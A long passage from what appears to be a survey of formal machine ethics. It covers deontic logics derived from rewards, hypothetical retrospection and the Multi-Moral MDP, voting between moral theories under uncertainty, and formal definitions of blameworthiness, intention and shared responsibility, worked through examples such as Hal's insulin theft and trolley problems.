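The drone's duty was to make success at least 70% likely, and it met that duty by choosing the right direction, even if the wind then blew it north. A formula that describes only where the drone ends up can't distinguish a drone that failed by chance from one that violated its duty.

For Hal, the logic gives a sensible answer about timing. He ought to take the insulin at the start, and if he wrongly waits and survives, he ought to take it then. But many people would say that a thief also owes his victim something, such as an apology or payment, and Hal has no such duty in this small model, which ends with the theft. Even if the model let him leave money, a reward that counts only deaths would make paying and not paying equally good, so he would have no obligation to pay.

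Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that in Horty's logic an obligation may not carry over after a wrong choice, because a different action may be optimal in the new situation. For example, if someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, it may not follow that they ought to go tomorrow, even though this seems obvious. They prove that a duty to bring something about eventually does carry over if the agent has acted optimally so far and couldn't have fulfilled it already.

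### When the reward is wrong

All these obligations come from the reward, so a bad reward produces bad obligations. With the reward from the first section, Hal ought to take the insulin, but if a penalty for theft rises from 3.3 to 3.5, past the threshold found earlier, he ought never to steal. Few people would accept that such a small adjustment could reverse a moral duty when nothing about Hal or Carla has changed.

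Shea-Blymyer and Abbas produced the same effect in a modified version of the motorway controller. With one set of weights, the car had an obligation not to collide on its next move, because yielding was its only optimal action. With another set, not yielding was also optimal, so the car lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively.

The drone is a more troubling case, because its reward describes a delivery job and nobody intended it as a statement about ethics. In this logic, "ought" means only "would do if it pursued its reward perfectly". Under the best policy for the delivery job, the drone crosses the playground, so it has a strategic obligation to make crossing very likely.

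Shea-Blymyer and Abbas largely accept this and turn it into an argument for the method. They argue that any reward already contains ethical and social values, which are hard for a designer to see in a table of numbers but become visible when stated as obligations. In their example, the designer of a nurse robot confirms that it has an obligation to help patients, but is surprised to learn that it also has an obligation to speed away to the next patient some of the time. This shows that the reward doesn't match what the designer wanted, not that nurses ought to speed.

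This reply is good but limited. "Hal ought to expose Carla to a 0.25 risk of death" is absurd as ethics, but it shows very clearly what is wrong with a reward that counts only total deaths. The reply also changes the purpose of the logic, which now only produces a list of obligations, while the designer's reaction to that list serves as the moral standard.

The designer also has to find the alarming items on that list. Even short formulas can produce more than 100,000 candidates, and most true ones are trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a tool that learns what a designer finds interesting. The designer scores ten random obligations from 0 to 100, then 20 more that the tool selects one at a time, after which the tool proposes ten. In a pilot study with four graduate students, the tool's proposals scored 66 on average, compared with 13 for random obligations. But the study was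 tiny, and it used a grid where the only thing at stake was whether the agent fell off a cliff. A tool that learns from a designer's interests may also be poor at finding problems the designer has never thought about.

A designer who already knows which obligations the machine should have can impose them directly, as in the work on changing policies, but these obligations no longer come from the reward. Makarova and Abbas suggest that they come from a second, unwritten reward that represents ethics, while the written one represents the job. They also notice that this explanation can be circular. If no ordinary reward can express a given obligation, which they suspect is sometimes the case, someone has to decide which histories are morally best, and the natural way to do that is to write down the obligation. Their algorithm doesn't need the unwritten reward, since it works only with the PCTL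 formula inside the obligation. In practice, an imposed obligation is a constraint on the policy, like those of Svegliato and colleagues but written in a richer language.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents a newer logic that gives every possible world a number for how morally desirable it is. An agent ought to take the action with the highest expected moral value given what it knows. One application is a puzzle about ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts. Rescuers don't know which shaft, and they can block only one against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. If the shafts are equally likely, blocking either saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If they learn where the miners are, they ought to block that shaft.

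Cignarale proves that the axioms of this logic are complete, so every formula that is true in all its models has a proof. The logic currently treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely, so it couldn't represent Hal's 0.6. Keeping moral value separate from the job would prevent a delivery reward from creating a duty to fly over a playground. But someone still has to choose the moral numbers, and the logic assumes all the agents agree on them.

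## Deciding when moral theories disagree

Most of the methods described so far use one standard at a time to judge Hal. But a machine's designers, owners and regulators may hold different moral theories, and a single designer may be unsure which theory is right.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hal doesn't know whether he will survive the next hour, and a probability can express that uncertainty. He may also be unsure whether saving his own life justifies stealing from Carla, which medical knowledge can't settle. Philosophers call this second kind moral uncertainty. As van de Poel (2025) notes, governments often face both at once. They may not know how a measure will affect the economy or people's mental health. Even with better data on those effects, they may be unsure whether to aim for the greatest good of the greatest number or to give separate weight to individual rights.

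Uncertainty about outcomes affects both what someone ought to do, as in the puzzle about the trapped miners, and whether they deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a similar example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor must choose among three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will very probably relieve it. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. If she gambled on one of those two and it happened to be the cure, she would still deserve blame. A fair judgement of her decision therefore depends on what she knew when she made it.

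### Hypothetical retrospection

In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson builds a method of moral deliberation on this idea. A person making a decision imagines the ways each option could turn out. From each imagined outcome, they look back and ask whether the decision was morally acceptable, given what they knew at the time and the values they hold now. They should choose an option that is acceptable from all these viewpoints.

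This is different from trying to avoid regret. Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it if the company booms, and still think they decided correctly. Hansson's main example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the alarm was still a good decision, because there could have been one. If there is a fire, the owner may wish they had bought a far more expensive sprinkler system, but they can reply that a fire was unlikely and that paying for sprinklers would have ruled out other investments.

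Nobody can examine every possible outcome, so Hansson recommends looking for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend. The comparison should also cover the same facts for every option. For example, a person might have to choose between 10,000 euros in a month and a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 30,000 euros in a year. Looking back after a month would be misleading because the lottery result would still be unknown, so the person should imagine looking back after a year. If no option is acceptable from every viewpoint, Hansson recommends the one that is least unacceptable from its worst viewpoint.

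An obvious objection is that this method adds nothing, because the person looks back with the knowledge and values they already have. Hansson replies that imagining an accident makes people think more seriously and concretely, which can change their conclusions. This is plausible for a risk manager, but putting a question in the past tense doesn't make a machine's calculation more serious, so the method has to be useful to a machine in some other way.

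### Arguments, attacks and a library

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the method into an algorithm. For each possible outcome of each action, the software generates an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led to that outcome. It then looks for attacks between arguments for different actions. Suppose that action $a_1$ leads to outcome $b_1$ and action $a_2$ leads to $b_2$. The argument from $b_1$ attacks the argument from $b_2$ if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

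1. Did $b_2$ violate a moral principle that $b_1$ did not?
2. Was $a_2$ more likely than $a_1$ to violate that principle?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether $b_1$ had more utility than $b_2$ and whether $a_1$ had more expected utility than $a_2$. An attack means the agent should have known better. If the outcome was bad but the chosen action had the higher expected utility, the answer to the second question is no and the attack fails. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its unattacked outcomes, and the software picks the action with the highest acceptability. Hansson's rule for hard cases, by contrast, depends only on the worst viewpoint.

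The test case is a university's automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system notices that all the other students borrowed the same book. If it recommends the book, it uses their data without consent. The student will then use the book with probability 0.6, which raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. Overall, the student passes with probability 0.54 if the system recommends the book and 0.3 if it doesn't. Kolker and colleagues tried five sets of values:

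| What counts morally | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Discovery matters immeasurably more than passing | No single figure | No single figure | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

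In the last row, every argument for ignoring the book attacks every argument for recommending it, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Ignoring the book is open to attack only if the student fails, which has probability 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3 and it wins.

In the first three rows, the algorithm chooses the action with the higher expected utility, as it always will when utility on a single scale is the only standard. An action can attack another only if it has more expected utility, so nothing can attack the best action, and every worse action has at least one outcome open to attack. The algorithm can change the choice only when theories conflict. With a single theory of this kind, it adds an explanation to the usual calculation but gives the same result, so any objection to maximising expected value applies to it too.

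The fourth row uses "utility classes", which give some outcomes absolute priority over others. Kolker and colleagues admit that this priority holds however unlikely the higher-class outcomes are. If a holiday is in a higher class than an apple, an agent will give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. They also argue that the method matches how people justify decisions, because it works like a complaint followed by a defence. This is a reasonable hope, but the library test was a software run in which no people judged whether the arguments were convincing.

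### The Multi-Moral MDP

The library system makes a single decision. Kolker and colleagues designed the Multi-Moral MDP for problems that take several steps. Their 2025 paper, the source of the insulin case, defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, s_0, H, M, C, L \rangle$. The states $S$, actions $A$, probabilities $P$ and horizon $H$ are those of an ordinary MDP, and $s_0$ is the starting state. A set $C$ of moral considerations, a set $M$ of moral theories and a ranking $L$ of the theories replace the reward.

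A moral consideration generalises a reward. It has five parts, and its values don't have to be numbers:

| Part | Utility | Ban on theft |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{W}$: the possible values | Any real number | "Broken" or "not broken" |
| $J$: the value of one transition | −10 for each death | "Broken" if the transition is a theft |
| $Q$: how values combine | Average, weighted by probability | "Broken" if there is any chance of a theft |
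| $\preceq$: which values are better | Higher numbers | "Not broken" |
| $\approx$: which values count as the same | Numbers that differ by less than a tiny amount | Identical values |

The ban doesn't require deciding how many deaths a theft is worth. But $Q$ must combine values step by step, as the Bellman equation does with rewards, so a moral view that can't be calculated this way doesn't fit the model.

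A moral theory consists of one or more considerations and a rule for when one argument attacks another. The arguments now support policies instead of actions, and each is made from the end of one history, but the critical questions are the same as before. The ranking $L$ gives each theory a number, which several theories can share, and lower numbers take priority. A higher-ranked theory blocks an attack if it favours the policy under attack.

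The non-acceptability of a policy $\pi$ measures how exposed it is to attack:

$$\mathcal{N}(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h)\,|X(\pi,h)|,$$

where $h$ ranges over the policy's histories and $X(\pi,h)$ is the set of successful attacks on the argument from $h$. The best policy is the one with the lowest non-acceptability, so there is always an answer, even in a dilemma.

### The insulin case under two theories

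Under utilitarianism alone, taking the insulin at once has a higher expected value than waiting throughout (−5 against −8.4), so only arguments for taking it can attack. The history in which Hal steals and both people live is better than either of the two histories in which he dies waiting, which have a total probability of 0.84. The history in which he waits and survives cannot be attacked, because no history has a better outcome. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.84, and taking the insulin has a non-acceptability of 0.

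Now add an absolute ban on theft with the same rank as utilitarianism. Waiting never breaks the ban and taking the insulin always does, so all four histories that follow the theft are open to attack. Counting each theory once per outcome, taking the insulin scores 1.0. Waiting still scores 0.84, so Hal should wait. The ranking makes a large difference:

| Theories | Waiting | Taking at once | Choice |
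|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism alone | 0.84 | 0 | Take |
| Utilitarianism and the ban, ranked equally | 0.84 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Utilitarianism ranked above the ban | 0.84 | 0 | Take |
| The ban ranked above utilitarianism | 0 | 1.0 | Wait |

"Ranked equally" is misleading for the second row. A policy that is certain to break the ban always scores 1.0, and one theory can add at most 1.0 to a rival's score. Even if Hal's risk of death were 0.99 an hour, waiting would score 0.9999 and still win. In this example, the ban therefore outweighs utilitarianism however many lives are at stake, as long as waiting has some chance of ending as well as the theft could.

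### How outcomes are divided up

The scores of 0.84 and 1.0 count each theory at most once per outcome. This fits the paper's description of non-acceptability as the probability of reaching an outcome that someone could fault. But the paper's formula, which is presented as equivalent, counts every attack separately. All three waiting histories attack each of the four theft histories, so taking the insulin scores 3.0 instead of 1.0. Waiting still scores 0.84, because only one theft history attacks each of its two bad outcomes.

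The verdict is the same here, but a serious objection to counting every attack is that the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Suppose the model also records which of four cupboards Hal finds the insulin in, a detail with no moral importance. There are now four histories in which he steals and both people live, and each attacks both of the histories in which he dies waiting. Waiting scores 4 × 0.84 = 3.36 and taking the insulin still scores 3.0, so the verdict is now that Hal should steal.

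The planner's code partly prevents this by merging histories that have the same value under every consideration, so the four cupboards would become one outcome again. But merging doesn't help if the outcomes differ slightly in value. Suppose Hal may break zero, one or two plates during the theft, and each plate counts as −0.01. The two histories in which he dies waiting merge into one, so taking the insulin scores 2.0. Waiting scores 3 × 0.84 = 2.52 and loses.

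Counting each theory once per outcome fixes both examples but leaves another weakness. The critical questions cover whether another outcome was better, but not by how much. If two hours without insulin are even slightly unpleasant, with a utility of, say, −0.01, then surviving the wait is a little worse than a theft that harms nobody. Utilitarianism can then attack every history of waiting, which raises that policy's score from 0.84 to 1.0, and the two policies tie.

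Hansson's own rule for hard cases is less affected by how outcomes are divided, because splitting an outcome into identical pieces doesn't change how bad the worst one is. But the rule requires a degree of unacceptability for each viewpoint, which in his method a person assigns by judgement.

### The planner and its tests

In the first stage, the planner finds the undominated policies, treating each consideration as an objective. Starting from $s_0$, it explores the states that promising policies could reach, and at each state and time it keeps a list of the combinations of values that no other combination beats. Estimates of the best achievable values guide the search, so it can skip parts of the model. In the insulin case with utility and a ban on theft, the planner discards the policy of waiting an hour and then taking the insulin, because it breaks the ban, just as taking the insulin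 at once does, and has a lower expected value. In the second stage, the planner lists the histories of the remaining policies and compares them by argument.

An extension adds an ordinary goal and a budget. Kolker and colleagues worry about "positive moral loops", such as an investment system that keeps donating to charity until its owner is bankrupt. The planner rejects policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget, picks the least objectionable of the rest, and breaks ties by cost. Because its policies depend on the time as well as the state, the system can donate for a while and then return to its job.

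The experiments used the larger version of the insulin case, with ten-minute steps. Hal has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house, and Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step without her insulin. If Hal leaves a large sum of money, it covers her costs with probability 0.7. Here the tests split utilitarianism into two theories, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's:

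| Theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steals | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's and a ban on theft, ranked equally | Steals | 0.237 |
| The same, but the ban allows theft with compensation | Steals and leaves the large sum | 0.147 |

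(The published table ranks Carla's welfare lower in the last run, but the score fits an equal ranking.)

Adding the ban raises the score from 0.109 to 0.237 but doesn't stop the theft, whereas in the small version it does. The increase of 0.128 equals 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, the chance that Hal avoids arrest and survives two steps. When theft with compensation is allowed, the increase is 0.038, or 30% of 0.128, and 30% is the chance that the money falls short. The ban therefore seems to count once against each history in which a theft happens. Hal usually dies or is arrested before he can steal anything, which is an odd reason for the ban to matter less. In the small version he steals immediately, so the ban counts against every history.

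Kolker and colleagues got an answer in under 80 milliseconds on a laptop in all the configurations they report. This is encouraging, but the model has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner's first stage left eight policies to compare in each of these five runs. The search saved little work, since it explored 243 of the 286 combinations. In a larger problem where every step had two possible results, 20 steps would produce about a million histories for each policy, and the planner would have to compare them with those of every other policy. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. They tested only versions of utility and absolute bans, so it is unclear how well the model would handle a theory such as virtue ethics.

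### Voting between theories

A ranking can't express that someone finds utilitarianism 60% likely to be right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory $i$ a credence $C_i$, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with all the credences adding up to 1. Each theory also has a choice-worthiness function $W_i$, which scores actions in the way a reward does. The simplest way to combine them is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, using the reward

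$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s').$$

This requires a common scale. Suppose Hal has credence $c$ in utilitarianism and $1-c$ in the ban on theft, under which a theft scores $-w$. Taking the insulin at once gains 3.4 by the utilitarian measure, so he should take it if $3.4c$ exceeds $(1-c)w$. With equal credences, the threshold for $w$ is 3.4, as it was for the theft penalty in the section on rewards. With a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism, it is 13.6. But neither theory fixes $w$, and either theory could be made to prevail in every dispute by making its scores large enough.

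Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose that each theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its scale. In their first method, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed number of votes for a whole episode. At each step, it can cast some of them for or against any action. The machine multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against each other, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

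They tested this on trolley problems in small grid worlds. In the classic version, a trolley will hit $X$ people unless the machine steps on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian program counts everyone harmed, and the deontological program counts only harm that the machine causes. Under Nash voting, whichever theory had the higher credence won, however large $X$ was. There was only one decision to make, so saving votes had no benefit and both programs used all of theirs. When each episode contained two trolley problems, and the number of people in the second was unknown at first, the programs saved some votes if little was at stake in the first.

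Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version, the machine can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The scores are:

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | $-X$ |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If $X$ is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option for both theories. But apart from minor artefacts, the machine always either pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence. It sometimes chose to divert the trolley when the programs had trained without knowing which opponent they faced. Training was also often unstable, and Ecoffet and Lehman note that in some cases a stable equilibrium may be impossible.

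Their alternative, variance voting, doesn't let the programs vote tactically. It calculates each theory's vote for an action, $v_i(s,a)$, by putting the theory's scores on a comparable scale:

$$v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total choice-worthiness expected under theory $i$ after action $a$, $\mu_i(s)$ is its average over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much the theory's scores typically vary between actions. The full formula has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. As in Nash voting, the machine multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that $X$ is 10, the credences are equal and this is the only situation the machine faces. The totals are then −0.27 for pushing the man, 0.49 for diverting the trolley and −0.21 for doing nothing, so the machine takes the compromise and diverts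 the trolley. In the experiments, the machine also diverted the trolley under variance voting when the credences were fairly close.

It was also sensitive to the stakes in the classic trolley problem, because $\sigma_i$ is an average over all the situations the machine may face, so a disaster stands out against ordinary cases. If $X$ never varied, raising it would increase the utilitarian scores and their spread by the same factor, and the votes wouldn't change. The strength of a theory's vote in one emergency therefore depends on what else the machine might encounter.

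Variance voting is flawed too, because an option that nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the classic trolley problem, with a score of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The machine never pressed the button, but in many cases it stopped diverting the trolley. In a one-off choice with ten people on the track, the formula requires a credence in utilitarianism above 0.5 to divert the trolley, or above 0.77 if the button is present. The button makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that the difference between one death and ten is small by comparison. Nash voting was unaffected. Hypothetical retrospection would be unaffected too, because an option that is worse by every theory can't attack anything.

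No adjustment is likely to remove all these faults. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that a voting rule without random choices can't have two desirable properties at once unless one theory dictates the result. The first is that the machine never chooses an action if every theory prefers another available one. The second is that adding an option the machine doesn't choose leaves its decision unchanged. Variance voting has the first property. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting has only the second, but they haven't proved it.

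### Ranking or credence

Ranking moral theories avoids the problem of scale because it doesn't require comparing the size of a utilitarian gain with the size of a broken rule. But the higher-ranked theory decides the outcome even when the policies differ very little by its standards. In the experiments on the larger insulin case, ranking Hal's welfare first meant that any chance of saving him justified a risk to Carla. When a theory scores outcomes numerically, one policy almost always scores at least slightly better than the others, so lower-ranked theories rarely affect the decision. An absolute ban is better suited to the top of a ranking because it leaves open the choice among all the policies that obey it.

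A fixed ranking also assumes that the order of importance never changes. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a child's welfare may matter more than keeping a promise in one situation and less in another. Fixed credences have a similar problem. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proposes adjusting them to the circumstances, separately for each action. In its example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a large stock of insulin. Its credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. But the robot has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for saving the insulin is unreliable. One of the paper's formulas reduces the credence in utilitarianism to 0.13 for that action only, and another reduces it to 0.2.

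It is reasonable to trust a theory less when the machine can't do the calculations it requires. In this example, though, the adjustment doesn't change the decision. The insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and the patient scores 3 under deontology, so weighting the scores by the original credences already puts the patient ahead by 1.2 to 0.6.

Using different credences for different actions can also make the robot choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In a variant with two forms of utilitarianism, one scores saving the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and the other scores them at 4 and 3. Both rank the insulin higher. After the adjustment, the credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, so the totals are 2.2 and 2.61 and the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in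 every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the reversal depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the second theory scored them at 1 and 0, the margin between them would be the same, but the totals would be 1 and 0 in favour of the insulin. It would be simpler to correct the unreliable prediction itself, for example by giving a probability that the blockade ends soon, and leave the credences unchanged.

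Credences suit a designer who is unsure which theory is right, or who wants to reflect how many people support each one. Rankings suit someone who puts one standard first, such as a regulator who insists that a machine obey the law above all else. When it is unclear which approach fits, the designer can run the model under several rankings or credences and see whether the policy changes. In the larger insulin case, four of the five sets of theories in the table led Hal to steal. He waited only when Carla's welfare was ranked above his own, so his designers would most need to decide whether to rank it that way.

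## Calculating blame and intention from the model

Suppose Hal takes Carla's insulin and she dies for lack of it. The options, probabilities and utilities that helped him decide can also help an investigator judge how far he is to blame for her death and whether he intended it.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) formally defines all three concepts. It treats moral responsibility as a combination of causation, blameworthiness and intention, but doesn't merge these into one score because it isn't clear how they should combine.

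### Degree of blameworthiness

The definition compares what the agent did with each thing it could have done instead. Let $a$ be the act, $a'$ an alternative and $\varphi$ the bad outcome, and let $\Pr_a(\varphi)$ be the probability of $\varphi$ if the agent does $a$. The act's effect on the outcome is

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr\nolimits_a(\varphi) - \Pr\nolimits_{a'}(\varphi)\big).$$

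An alternative action affects blame for an outcome only if it would have made that outcome less likely. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it would give one of them a 0.8 chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. Someone who doesn't pull the lever has some blame for that one person's death and none for the other five deaths.

Blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame him much for doing nothing, although his choice raised Tom's probability of dying from 0 to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce $\delta$ according to the costs $c(a)$ and $c(a')$:

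$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi}\ \frac{N - \max\big(c(a') - c(a),\,0\big)}{N}.$$

The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of $db_N$ across the alternatives. $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame.

In the insulin case, Hal's three policies can serve as the acts. Taking the insulin at once gives Carla a 0.25 chance of dying and waiting throughout gives her none, so $\delta$ is 0.25. For the cost, let Hal's own death count as 10 and nothing else count. Taking the insulin then costs him 2.5 on average and waiting throughout costs 8.4, a difference of 5.9. His blame for Carla's death depends on $N$, which must be above 8.4:

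| $N$ | Fraction of blame that remains | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Comparing the theft with the policy of waiting an hour first gives lower figures, so the comparison with waiting throughout determines the score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective, and in this example the choice of size changes the result by a factor of three.

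The definition also has the stranger result that a man who dies rather than rob his neighbour scores much higher for blame than one who robs her. If Hal waits throughout, his degree of blameworthiness for his own death is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, with no reduction, because stealing has a lower cost in the model than waiting. A modeller could soften this result by counting Hal's reluctance to steal as a cost.

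Part of the oddity comes from the word "blame". By this definition, someone who diverts a trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for that one death, if the model assigns the alternative no higher cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might call this responsibility instead. Psychologists often separate the two. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Shaver's theory of blame, in which an excuse or justification can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

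The score depends only on what someone could have known beforehand, so Hal's score is the same whether Carla dies or survives. Whether the theft caused her death is a separate question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite research by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people make a similar distinction. People judge how wrong an act is largely by the agent's state of mind, but their judgements about punishment also depend on what happened.

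### Whose probabilities, and which alternatives

A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug is safe because he never read the warnings. Judging them by their own probabilities would excuse them both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities the doctor should have had, but they expect people to disagree about what a reasonable person would believe.

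The score can depend heavily on whose probabilities are used, as in the earlier variant where Carla may keep a spare supply. Hal's own estimate of her risk is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.10 when $N$ is 10. If a glance in her fridge would have shown him that she had no spare, an investigator could reasonably use the higher risk of 0.5, which doubles the score. If Hal had convinced himself that she certainly had a spare, his own probabilities would give a score of 0. For a machine, the probabilities usually come from its designers or from the data they chose, so a manufacturer could make its product look less blameworthy by underestimating the risks.

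The list of alternatives matters just as much. Suppose Hal could have asked Carla to share, and she would have agreed, leaving each of them with a 0.05 risk of death. Compared with asking, the theft raised her risk by 0.20. Asking would also have been safer for Hal, so protecting himself is no excuse, and his blame score rises from 0.10 to 0.20. This seems right, since not asking is probably the worst thing he did, but a model without that option would leave it out of the score.

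In the model, an agent may not be to blame for an outcome that would have happened anyway. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he hadn't used the poison. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died either way, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable because no such backup plan is certain to work in real life. But if the plan had a 99% chance of working, Jones would still score at most 0.01 for a deliberate murder. His intention would have to account for nearly all of his guilt, and the theory has no rule for how much weight to give intention.

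### Sharing responsibility between agents

Other people's behaviour can have the same effect as Black's plan. Suppose a group of fishermen destroys a fish stock, and each justifiably expected the others to overfish. None could have saved the stock alone, so each has a low score, although together they could easily have saved it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as one agent and then dividing its blame, but they do not specify how to divide it.

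*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. In its example, two cars approach a junction in snow. If car A brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2; for car B, the probability is 0.6. If neither brakes, they crash. If both brake, they still crash with probability 0.12, so braking can lower the probability of a crash by at most 0.88.

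To find each car's share, begin with both cars doing whatever makes a crash least likely. Then switch them, one at a time, to what they actually did, and note how much each switch raises the probability of a crash. If neither car braked, the figures are:

| | Increase if switched first | Increase if switched second | Share (the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Car B | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

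The shares add up to 0.88. Mu and Najib prove that they always add up to the avoidable part, so responsibility can't disappear when many agents are involved, as it does with the fishermen. If we instead compared each car's behaviour with braking while holding the other car's behaviour fixed, the shares would be 0.80 and 0.40. These add up to 1.20, which is more than the avoidable 0.88.

Car A has the larger share because its brakes work better. This makes sense if the model starts at the junction, but it also means that neglecting a car's brakes lowers its share. If car B had no working brakes, its share would be 0 and car A's would be 0.80. To hold car B's owner responsible, the model would have to start earlier, with the decision to drive a car without working brakes. Mu and Najib say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility, though they hope their method will help others do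 so.

### What the agent was trying to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intention starts from a simple test, by which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. This test fails when someone has two sufficient motives. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb under a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and prison is worth −200. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both and he has a 10% chance of going to prison. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb, because the 50 he gains from killing Sibella outweighs the expected loss of 20 from prison. The same is true if Sibella were going to die anyway, so by the simple test he intends neither death.

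Under the full definition, an agent intends to affect the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were held fixed as the act would leave them. His reason is removed if some alternative is then at least as good as the act. For Louis, this happens only when both deaths are fixed, so he intends to affect both. The intended result is the best one the agent thinks possible. For example, when a patient dies during a risky operation, the surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but the intended result was a cure.

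The definition gives a plausible verdict on Hal, if his utilities are the rewards in the model:

| What is fixed as the theft would leave it | Value of taking the insulin | Value of waiting throughout | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −8.4 | Take |
| Whether Carla dies | −5 | −10.9 | Take |
| Whether Hal dies | −5 | −2.5 | Wait |

Hal would still steal if Carla's fate were already settled, so her death is a side effect. He would not steal if his own fate were settled, so he intends to affect whether he lives. Since the theft gives him only a 0.75 chance of living, it might be more natural to say that he hopes to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point about someone who buys a lottery ticket.

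The verdict can depend on how the modeller divides up events. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops short of the five people only because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is right when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This rule is sensible for people, but it is unclear what a machine can imagine beyond the variables its designer gave it. A similar problem arose with Dennis and Fisher's smart home, which refused to evacuate because of how they had modelled the lights.

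### Comparing a policy with the best and the worst

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test requires the agent's utilities. These are easy to find if a designer wrote them into an MDP, but an investigator may have only the machine's learned policy. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the policy and a model of the machine's environment. They want to distinguish intended harm from negligence and accident, because manufacturers of machines that harm people intentionally should arguably face a higher standard of accountability.

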